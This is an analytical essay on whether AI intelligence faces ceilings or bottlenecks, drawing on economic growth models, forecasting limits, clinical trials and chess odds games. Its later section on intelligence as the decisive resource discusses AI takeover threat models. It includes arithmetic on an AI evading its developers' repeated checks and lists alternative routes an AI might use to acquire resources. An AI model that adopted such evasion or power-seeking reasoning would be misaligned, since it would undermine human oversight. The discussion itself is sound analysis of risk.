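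Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) built a prediction method for cases that look the same to an algorithm because its training data leave out something an expert can see. The method tests whether experts can tell such cases apart, and uses their judgement selectively to improve the predictions. Here the experts have information the machine lacks, but a machine could also have the advantage, for example if it had read every local newspaper in a country before an election and the human forecasters had read only three.

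A better reasoner could beat people in two ways. It could make fuller use of information that everyone already has, which would bring q closer to p, or it could work out what other information to gather, which would lower the floor. Neither would help with facts that don't exist yet. If a million voters will decide on election day, no amount of reading a month earlier will reveal their choices.

We can't easily tell how much of the world is like those voters, because nobody can observe the floor directly. An election happens once, and we can't work out from the result whether the winner's chance was 70% or 95%. If the best human forecasters have an average error of 0.22, the floor might be 0.21 or 0.05.

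The usual evidence for a high floor is that many people have tried to do better and failed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one study for their claim, a 2020 paper by Matthew Salganik and colleagues that used a mass collaboration of scientists to measure how predictable people's lives are. Poor predictions by many teams are some evidence of a high floor, but only for the data and methods those teams had. They are weak evidence about elections, and weaker still about persuasion. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that weather prediction has steadily improved, but argue that this progress won't carry over to predicting people's lives, pandemics, or the success of books and films.

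### Reasoning between the facts

Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes at length on Noahpinion, says that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental". He invites readers to talk to Anthropic's model Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and compare. He thinks the model is smarter, yet there has been no explosion.

Sosin argues that we have only "a thin scatter of facts about the world", and that reasoning fills the space between them. He says this works extremely well in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, because their solution spaces are fairly smooth and people can check the answers. But most of what matters depends on complex systems, where the known facts are a much weaker guide to what lies between them. If a thermometer reads 18°C at noon and 20°C at one o'clock, it probably read about 19°C at half past twelve. But you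 can't tell from a share's price on Monday and Wednesday whether there was a panic on Tuesday. Sosin says a smarter reasoner would fill in the simple gaps faster and better, but new facts would still have to come from contact with reality.

Sosin's account fits what happened in 2026, when AI settled long-standing open problems in mathematics while most people's lives changed little. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith also quotes, instead blames the slow economic effects on bottlenecks such as governance. If Teslo is right, more intelligence could be producing many useful ideas that institutions are slow to use. That would also fit what happened in 2026, so we can't tell from the overall pace of change which account is correct.

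Sosin is right that we can't get new measurements by thinking alone. But the facts we already have may have many implications that nobody has noticed, as the facts about CRISPR did for 25 years. AlphaFold is harder for Sosin to explain, because proteins are the kind of complex system in which he expects reasoning to work poorly. A better reasoner might also choose better experiments and so get more new facts from the same laboratory.

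### Transformation without greater intelligence

Smith takes the ceiling seriously and suggested something similar about a year before Chollet did. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody could be much better than that at choosing lunch. Smith adds that even unlimited data might not help much in predicting a chaotic system.

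But in July 2026 Smith argued on Noahpinion that AI could transform the economy even if no machine ever became much cleverer than a clever person. One reason is that companies can copy AI agents and build more data centres to run them whenever they choose to invest, while the supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city.

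Running more copies of a forecaster does not reduce irreducible error. If a thousand copies of a perfect forecaster all assign an event a probability of 0.7, the expected squared error is still 0.21. The copies can, however, do a thousand times as much work, including gathering information that no single forecaster had time to find.

Smith's next reason concerns unwritten know-how. Germany's Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody, even at Zeiss, knows exactly how the company makes them, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. Chinese rare-earth refiners spent four decades building up similar tricks. Smith imagines a rival refiner that fits its plant with sensors and its workers with recording glasses and gloves. An AI could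 combine the recordings, suggest small changes and learn from the ones that worked. It would need to process a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't have to be a genius.

Smith's most ambitious idea is "cloud laws", regularities that technology could exploit but that are too complex and diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. His example is language. Researchers looked for the principles of human communication for decades and made little progress. Then large language models learned to write like people, although nobody fully understands how they do it. Smith suggests that economies, plasmas and turbulent air might also follow cloud laws. If they do, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can keep up, because each person can grasp only so much and has to simplify it further to explain it to the others.

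Language is an imperfect example, because people could already speak. Language models showed that a machine can learn patterns nobody can write down, but they don't show whether there are useful patterns that no person can follow at all. Protein folding is better evidence, since people could not predict it unaided. But plasmas and economies may be chaotic, or there may be too little data to learn their laws. In a reply to a reader on Noahpinion, Smith agreed that the whole post was speculative.

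If cloud laws exist, it is less clear that intelligence has reached a ceiling. Chollet counts memory and speed as separate from intelligence, so for him a machine that used cloud laws to predict recessions might be no more intelligent than an economist. On the broader definition, which includes predicting well, the machine would be far more intelligent. The ceiling would then apply only to how efficiently a mind learns, which matters much less to anyone who wants to predict recessions.

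### What would refute the position

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction fails if an AI consistently and clearly beats trained teams that have simple tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, already calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion false or soon to be false. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses. One such weakness is poor calibration, such as giving a 60% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. In that example, an AI that corrected only this mistake would win by 0.01. If it won by several times as much, it would probably be distinguishing cases that people had treated as alike, and Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly call that human failure a minor weakness.

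A test of persuasion has to involve a real sacrifice by the person being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier evaluation in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They also wonder whether to allow for human persuaders' limited patience. That seems too generous if the question is what AI could do to the world, since a chatbot that talks someone out of their savings does the same harm even if it succeeds by never getting tired.

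Chollet's claim would fail if a machine starting with the same knowledge as talented people learned unfamiliar tasks from, say, a tenth of the examples they need. Matching the starting knowledge would be difficult, since a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read. Sosin's claim would be in doubt if AI systems kept finding important results in biology or economics using only data that were already available, and later measurements confirmed those results.

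If the position is right, AI systems' lead over the best human teams in these areas should stop growing, even as developers keep adding computing power. The evidence would be especially strong if several very different systems levelled off at about the same score. Even then, someone might find a new source of information that allows further progress.

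## The case that intelligence is one input among many

People who hold the third position accept that superintelligence is possible and would be useful, but they think intelligence is only part of what it takes to cure a disease or bring clean water to a city. Such projects also need experiments, materials, money and other people's consent, which greater intelligence doesn't automatically provide. For example, a machine might design a better drug than any chemist could, and patients might still wait years for it. People who hold this position expect similar delays in most of an advanced AI's work.

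### Amodei's five limits

Amodei is more hopeful about AI than most people who make this argument. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. But he also gives a careful list of five things that would limit them.

One limit on what intelligence can do is the speed of the outside world, which constrains experiments on living things and work with hardware, existing software and other people.

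A lack of data can also limit what intelligence achieves. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

He also lists intrinsic complexity. Even an enormous increase in computing power would let anyone predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.

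Humans also limit what intelligence can achieve. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts work well technically, but Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced their effect. An AI could also do many things only by breaking laws or harming people, which he assumes a well-designed AI would not want to do. This limit depends on the AI's values, because an AI willing to break the law would face fewer constraints, and Amodei treats that possibility as a risk.

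The last limit is physical law. Nothing can travel faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei thinks physical laws are the only absolute limits. He expects AI to find ways around the others over time, though they may never disappear. An AI might invent laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals, build instruments that collect missing data, or help create jurisdictions where drug trials involve less bureaucracy.

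In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei guesses that powerful AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. More than half of the field's progress arguably comes from major discoveries, made about once a year, that usually give biologists a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or lengthy searching. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AIs could work on them at the same time.

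He stops at a tenfold speed-up because experiments and equipment need a certain number of attempts, and each attempt takes time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average pace would be at least as fast in the first case. He doubts that so much could arrive in the first year, so he seems to think of experiments mainly as a delay at the start.

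A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei gives no reason why AI would stay only a bit smarter than the best humans during those years. Amodei does expect AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still apply. His answer depends on those limits holding, and he has argued that intelligence can eventually overcome most of them. If a much smarter AI could overcome them much sooner, the critic's objection is serious.

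### How much faster thinking helps

Suppose a project takes ten years, five spent thinking and five spent running experiments. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take five years, making it only twice as fast. If thinking had taken up nine of the ten years, the project would shrink to one year, a tenfold speedup.

More generally, if thinking takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

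speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Speed of thinking | Gain if thinking is 50% of the time | Gain if thinking is 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 1.82 times | 5.26 times |
| 100 times faster | 1.98 times | 9.17 times |
| Infinitely fast | 2 times | 10 times |

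The result holds only if everything else takes as long as before. Faster thinking alone can't shorten an experiment, but better thinking can make some experiments unnecessary. Suppose the five years of experiments consist of ten rounds of six months each. If a better scientist needed only four rounds, the project would take two years, a fivefold gain. Amodei similarly says that AI might learn enough from a first round of experiments to go straight to the key questions in the second. The gain would still be limited, because a project that needs even one round would take at least six months.

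The same arithmetic applies to how much people can produce. Let I be the amount of intelligence available and P the amount of everything physical, such as laboratories, machines and materials. If the two substitute poorly for each other, output might be

Y = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

With I and P both at 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 raises output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 raises output to 1.98. As I grows without limit, 0.5/I shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 2P, which it can never exceed, however intelligent the AI is.

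Here the crucial assumption is how poorly the two inputs substitute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. In the formula above it is 0.5. For other elasticities σ, the formula becomes

Y = (0.5 × I^r + 0.5 × P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, this turns into the square root of I × P. The next table keeps P at 1.

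| Elasticity | Output when I is 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Output has a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and other inputs is below 1. Intelligence may have diminishing returns, but that doesn't imply a ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, each extra unit of intelligence adds less than the one before, yet output can grow forever.

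### Making physical things

In *Intelligence saturation*, the neuroscientist Kording uses "saturation" to mean that more intelligence keeps helping with a task but helps less and less. Kording's example is a baseball player, whose brain does impressive calculations to predict where the ball will go. Even an infinitely clever brain would not let the player reach every ball, because arms move only so fast.

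Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu built a model that applies this idea to the economy. They divide it into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely by processing information, and a physical sector, where work needs bodies or machines in a particular place. In the model, AI rapidly expands the first sector, while the second grows slowly. The two are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. An AI can write a perfect lesson plan, for example, but students still benefit from a teacher in the room.

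Kording says that everything in the model depends on how easily one sector's output can replace the other's, and that nobody is measuring this. With different settings, the model can produce either explosive growth or almost no effect. Kording thinks the realistic settings lie in between, but until someone measures substitution, this is a judgement about the economy that the model can't confirm.

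In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Fukuyama reaches a similar conclusion without a model. He argues that a shortage of intelligence isn't holding back growth today, since humanity has more brainpower than ever. Growth depends on making physical objects, and inventors have always done that by building something, watching it fail and changing the design. He thinks the success of software has misled people. A company can copy a program almost without limit, but a manufacturer that wants to sell twice as many cars has to make twice as many.

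Fukuyama goes too far when he says that no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how material objects behave. Engineers already simulate bridges and aircraft wings well enough to reject many bad designs before building them. He needs only the weaker claim that some testing will always be necessary.

The obvious reply to both is that P can grow. If intelligence can build more robots, laboratories and factories, the ceiling of 2P rises. One reader told Kording that the argument depends on robots, and that a lack of intelligence may now hold them back more than a lack of hardware does. If so, a clever enough AI would speed up physical work almost as much as mental work. Smith similarly argues on Noahpinion that robots, like data centres, are capital that people can keep building, and that better batteries have made it much easier to power machines that move around.

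Suppose AI-run factories doubled the stock of robots and other equipment every two years. The ceiling that equipment sets on output would double at the same rate, and after 20 years it would be 1,024 times as high. Equipment would still limit how fast output grew, but it would no longer set a permanent maximum. If each doubling took 20 years instead, the ceiling would be only twice as high after the same period.

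This reply works for inputs that factories can make, but it works less well for land, the time a patient's body takes to respond to a drug, or a neighbour's consent to a new power line.

### Weak links

Economists have developed the idea of scarce inputs furthest in models of "weak links". A restaurant with an infinitely fast cook still serves no more meals than its waiters can carry. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can then do it instantly.

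Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an example from Jones in which cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, and GDP would rise by only 19% even if AI replaced all of it. The formula above gives this figure when the elasticity is 0.2 and intelligence is unlimited. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same change would double GDP, so the 19% figure should be quoted with its elasticity.

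In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a fuller model in which output depends on many essential tasks. Even if machines performed every task but one in infinite quantities, total output would be no greater than the output of the remaining task. Firms hand a task to machines when that becomes cheaper than paying people. Machines then improve faster than people do, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the American industries Jones and Tonetti studied.

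They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly because earlier research on how easily capital replaces labour mostly found values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which peaked at about 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, one would expect their share to have risen.

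Jones and Tonetti find that most growth in American business since 1950 came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but existing machines had improved just as quickly, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. This estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how many tasks firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti got those numbers by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call the measurement "heroic" themselves.

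The model's forecasts vary enormously with what it assumes about AI. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, compared with about 2% for the past 150 years. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. That is impossible in a real economy, but it shows that the model has no permanent ceiling. Weak links hold growth back only until machines can do all the essential tasks.

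The critics disagree about when that last step will happen. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Coey was discussing an earlier draft, which suggested that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Because these forecasts are so sensitive to their assumptions, they are more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting what will happen.

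Jones adds that weak links may make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even while they delay its benefits. Improving a chain requires strengthening every weak link, but breaking any one link ruins it. For example, a person with an AI that was superhuman only at programming could do great damage by hacking the financial system.

### Power and permission

Some of the scarcest inputs are social and political rather than physical. Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that AGI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities. He replies that engineers already know what a good water system looks like. In his account, residents don't want to pay more, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses don't want the streets torn up, and in many poor countries armed gangs profit from reselling water. A superintelligence might understand these obstacles perfectly, but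 Fukuyama thinks it would have no way to overcome them.

That is probably right about water pipes, but an invention can sometimes avoid a political obstacle. Mobile phones reached hundreds of millions of people whose governments had never connected them to a landline. A cheap enough household purifier might similarly provide clean water without the finance minister's approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most general version of the argument. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they complain that the idea of superintelligence has clouded people's reasoning, and they distinguish an AI's capability from its power. For example, a hospital could own an AI that diagnoses better than any doctor and still not let it prescribe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI.

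Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to take decades, because new methods have to become products, people have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to change. They think each stage limits how fast AI can spread. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads, and could get more of it only as the cars became safer. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The larger gains came after owners rearranged the building around many small motors.

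*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that the easy gains may already have been made. Earlier technology has sped up much of the work that AI can now do, so where work is still slow, the cause is often regulation or another outside constraint. American air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, though its drawbacks are obvious. In some fields, greater productivity only intensifies competition. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many arguments, neither side gains an advantage and the judge has more to read.

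This argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. The theorems that AI proved in 2026 therefore don't count against the argument. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an AI, unlike a motor, might draw up a factory's new layout, write the software and train the staff. That could shorten the stages in which people don't know what to do, but it would help less where they know what to do and object to it.

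### The case of clinical trials

Drug trials are a good test of these arguments because Amodei and his critics disagree about them in detail. Amodei attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work, since detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. Approval can be quick when a drug works very well, as with the COVID mRNA vaccines, which took nine months. He has since suggested that trials might take about a year with AI designing better drugs.

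Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, has an unusually good animal model in rats, for example, and 83.7% of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. Broken bones are infrequent, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years. That costs $500 million to $1 billion, which few companies will pay.

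Both are partly right. Suppose 500 patients in a trial take a new drug, 500 don't, and ten of those who don't (2%) break a bone within a year. If the drug prevents every fracture, the result is ten fractures against none, which would happen by luck in only about one in 1,000 trials of a useless drug. If it prevents 30% of fractures, the result is about ten against seven. That difference is too small to show that the drug works, so the company needs a far larger or longer trial. A much better drug would therefore be quicker to test. But companies can often be confident that an osteoporosis drug will work modestly, and that confidence saves no time.

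Even an excellent drug can have side effects that take years to appear. Teslo also points out that a drug against ageing might need decades of follow-up to show that people live longer. AI needs data from human bodies to learn to design better drugs, so slow trials delay improvements that might make the trials faster.

Teslo mainly criticizes governance. Trials can be shorter if they measure something that reliably predicts the outcome, such as bone density, which predicts fractures. Researchers spent 12 years getting regulators to accept bone density for osteoporosis trials. Teslo says this took so long because companies held the data separately, nobody had much reason to fund the work, and the approval process was long and opaque, not because of the science. Teslo recommends reforms such as Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and sponsors only have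 to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites can start giving patients drugs in about half the time American sites need.

### A cap or a delay

In the first few years, a permanent ceiling and a temporary bottleneck look almost the same. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and unlimited intelligence, output stays at 2 if P never grows. If P doubles every five years, output is 2.3 after one year and 32 after twenty. The difference between 2 and 2.3 would be hard to detect in real economic data, so slow change soon after a major advance in AI is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling.

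It would be more useful to measure the scarce input itself. If AI is reducing the need for experiments, biologists should need fewer rounds of them, or fewer patients, for each successful drug. If robots are removing the physical limit, the number of working robots should take less time to double. If experiments are a hard limit, the number needed per discovery would stay the same through several generations of better AI.

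In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of workers moves into physical jobs. That shift would suggest that AI was taking over mental work while physical work remained scarce. If robots then began to take the physical jobs too, physical work would become less of a bottleneck.

The best evidence on how much rules and institutions limit AI's effects would come from places that use the same AI under different laws. If countries with quicker approval got new treatments years earlier without any loss of safety, voters and governments elsewhere could remove the delay. If those countries gained little, the limit would more likely lie in biology. Even then, observation could show only that nobody had found a way around the limit so far. Proving that nobody ever could would require a stronger argument, such as one based on the laws of physics.

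## The case that intelligence is the decisive resource

People who hold the fourth position agree that money, equipment and permission matter. But they think a capable enough mind could get them, so a shortage of any one would rarely stop it for long.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes this case at length. The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats an AI takeover as one of several dangers, which also include a takeover by whoever controls the AI. A reader could reject these predictions of disaster and still accept the claim that intelligence brings power, since an AI with good aims would need power too. According to Lawfare's review,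 Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves some questions open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

### Brains on a budget

On The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel gives a good list of the brain's handicaps, though he doubts that true superintelligence is possible. A brain has to grow from a few thousand genes, run on the food a person can find, and fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. An artificial network can keep growing as long as someone supplies the computing power.

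Neurons are also slow. The fastest fire about 100 times a second, while transistors can switch billions of times a second. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. A billion operations a second would then do the work of a million spikes, which is 10,000 times the speed of a neuron. They offer this to illustrate what is physically possible and don't claim to know how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would need. The calculation also leaves out how much hardware would be needed. A brain has billions of neurons working at once, so matching it at high speed would take a lot.

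The obvious objection is that evolution would have made us cleverer if greater intelligence had been an advantage. Our ancestors competed with one another for hundreds of thousands of years. If the cleverest had consistently raised more children, intelligence should have kept rising until further increases no longer helped.

But evolution stops increasing intelligence when the drawbacks of a little more outweigh the benefits, and the drawbacks are very different for a machine. The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of a resting body's energy. A person with a brain 10% larger would therefore need about 2% more food every day, including during famines. Twenty watts of electricity costs about $25 a year. Today's AI hardware uses far more power than a brain, but its owners can pay for it.

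Natural selection also acts on only some of the benefits of intelligence. If a hunter invents a better trap, the neighbours can copy it without having the inventor's energy-intensive brain. Brain size may also be a poor measure of how much intelligence evolved. In *New report*, which introduces his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggests that most of the difference between us and our ape-like ancestor Australopithecus was probably better "software".

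The objection still has some force. For a person living on the savannah, being slightly cleverer seems not to have been worth a little extra food or a more dangerous birth, so intelligence evidently doesn't bring great power in every setting. But that person had no library, factory or bank account to use it on, so we can infer little from this about how much intelligence could achieve now.

### Copies that share what they learn

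Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital minds that grow as computing gets cheaper. These minds can read several books in seconds, think faster when given more hardware, and hold far more in working memory than people can. They can move between computers. Their owners can copy them exactly, along with everything they have learned, and the copies can pool their later experience.

The ability to copy an AI may matter most. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. If an AI learned to do the same work, its owner could have 1,000 equally skilled copies the next day, provided there were enough computers and robots. If each copy worked for one day and shared what it had learned, every copy could draw on 1,000 days of experience, or nearly three years.

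This has limits. Genewein and colleagues warn that a record of what someone else did may not contain enough information to learn how to make the decision yourself. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, so 1,000 of them may all miss the same thing. The brain may also have advantages over machines. Its analogue computation could be more energy-efficient, and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines may not be forced to do the same.

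Even so, Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if we count groups of AIs working together.

To a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, one day in the outside world would feel like 27 years. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, such a mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world.

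### How small edges add up

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might need to be far superior in only one or two respects to win. People have often come to dominate others through fairly small advantages in technology and planning. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no different from those of the people they conquered. The example is mixed, because the Spanish were also helped by smallpox, which was luck, and by many thousands of local allies, whom it took skill to recruit.

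The arithmetic of repeated contests supports the argument better. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each of a series of independent contests, and whoever wins the majority wins overall.

| Number of contests | Chance of winning the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

An edge too small to notice in one contest becomes almost decisive over a thousand. This is how a casino makes money.

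The result depends on the contests being independent. If 101 investments all depend on whether there is a recession, they amount to one contest, and the chance of success is still 55%. The result also depends on being able to survive losses. A trader can lose 45 of every 100 trades and still get rich, but an AI hiding a plot from its developers may have to avoid detection every time. If it has a 95% chance of getting through each of 20 independent checks, it has only about a 36% chance of getting through them all.

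### Finding another way

An AI that has designed a drug but has no laboratory could persuade a university to test the drug. It could also do paid work online and hire a laboratory, or write better software for robots that a company already owns. Suppose each plan has an independent 20% chance of working. Someone who can think of two plans would succeed 36% of the time, while someone who can think of ten would succeed 89% of the time. A more intelligent mind should think of more plans, and better ones.

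This is a reasonable reply to people who examine one route, find it blocked and conclude that the goal is out of reach.

The reply is weaker when every plan faces the same obstacle. However the AI pays for its drug trial, it still has to wait for patients' bodies to respond. If the law requires a regulator's approval, all ten legal plans need it.

Some obstacles also involve people who resist. Banks look for fraud and companies repair their software after an attack, and both can use AI to do so. The outcome depends on the difference in ability between the two sides, so an AI that could easily outwit today's banks might struggle against banks defended by an AI almost as good. The argument that a single AI could take over is therefore much stronger if that AI gets far ahead of all the others, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

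### Chess with a piece missing

Chess is one of the few activities in which we can measure how much skill makes up for a lack of resources. The Leela Chess Zero team notes that for more than 20 years, ordinary matches between people and engines have been too one-sided to be interesting.

Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

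1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached. Common estimates put the best engines at around 3,500, though this figure is approximate because engines mostly play one another. With a gap of 600 rating points, the stronger side scores about 97% of the game points, counting a win as one point and a draw as half.

In a chess game at odds, the stronger side starts without one or more of its pieces. Versions of the chess engine Leela trained for such games have done remarkably well against titled players, including grandmasters, who hold the highest title. In *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the Leela team writes that for decades people thought a master with an extra rook would obviously beat any machine in a slow game.

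| Engine's handicap | Human's time | Opponents | Engine's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmaster Awonder Liang | 80% of 10 games |
| Knight | Longer | Awonder Liang | 38% of 4 games |
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 83% of 18 games |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 75% of 59 games |
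| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 71% of 31 games |
| Queen, in exchange for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 41% of 34 games |

*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports the Liang results, and *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the Lenderman result. Xiong was playing for a $300 prize described in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). He was the only entrant to win it, although several other grandmasters tried.

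More time helps human players a great deal. When Leela started without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games but only 2,321 in slow ones. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, would be about even with Leela if it started without a knight and the games allowed ten minutes plus five seconds a move. At three minutes plus two seconds a move, he thought Nakamura would need Leela to start without a rook instead. By that estimate, the extra time was worth about as much to Nakamura as the difference between a rook and a knight.

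In January 2025 the former US champion Joel Benjamin played eight slow games with an extra knight against the engine Leela and narrowly won the match, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. After the Jerusalem games, Kaufman estimated that a person would need a rating of about 2,600 to break even in slow games with an extra knight, 2,400 with an extra rook and perhaps 2,000 with two extra knights. If the engine is rated 3,500 with all its pieces, starting without one knight lowers its rating by about 900 points and starting without two lowers it by about 1,500.

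Leela comes back from these handicaps by keeping the position complicated, so that people have many chances to go wrong. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* explains that it tends to play the trickiest move rather than the strongest one and avoids trading pieces. In Jerusalem, everyone who started with an extra rook and beat it scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, while some people who scored 90–92% lost.

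This stops working when too few pieces are left to cause trouble. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, but beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter traded pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that they could easily consider each one.

The evidence has weaknesses. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that casual online results overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. The chess programmer Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objects that fast games prove little because anyone can make a silly mistake in them. Kaufman accepts that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. The Jerusalem games partly answer this objection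 because they were slow and offered prize money, but nobody there was rated above 2,463.

### Room above human experts

Chess could be unusual in leaving so much room for improvement, so Sotala looks for a more general answer in research on how people become experts. He treats capability as the ability to learn, from small amounts of information, which actions will best achieve a goal.

On this account, experts do well because practice has taught them what to expect. Sotala describes a firefighter who was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The fire seemed too hot and too quiet, and he ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He at first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the fire didn't match the pattern of a normal kitchen fire. In less familiar situations, experts imagine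 how events might unfold. Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on people at both recognising patterns and this kind of mental simulation.

Practice helps only if people find out how well they did. Sotala reports a 1992 comparison by James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters showed real expertise, but stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists did not. Yet chess engines still beat chess masters when the engine plays without one of its rooks. So even people who practise for years with quick, clear feedback can still be far from the best possible performance.

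The failures are harder to interpret. The remaining error may be irreducible, or one person may see too few cases in a career to learn from. If the problem is too few cases, an AI could do better by studying the records of 10,000 parole officers. But those records don't show how the prisoners who were refused parole would have behaved.

### From the board to the world

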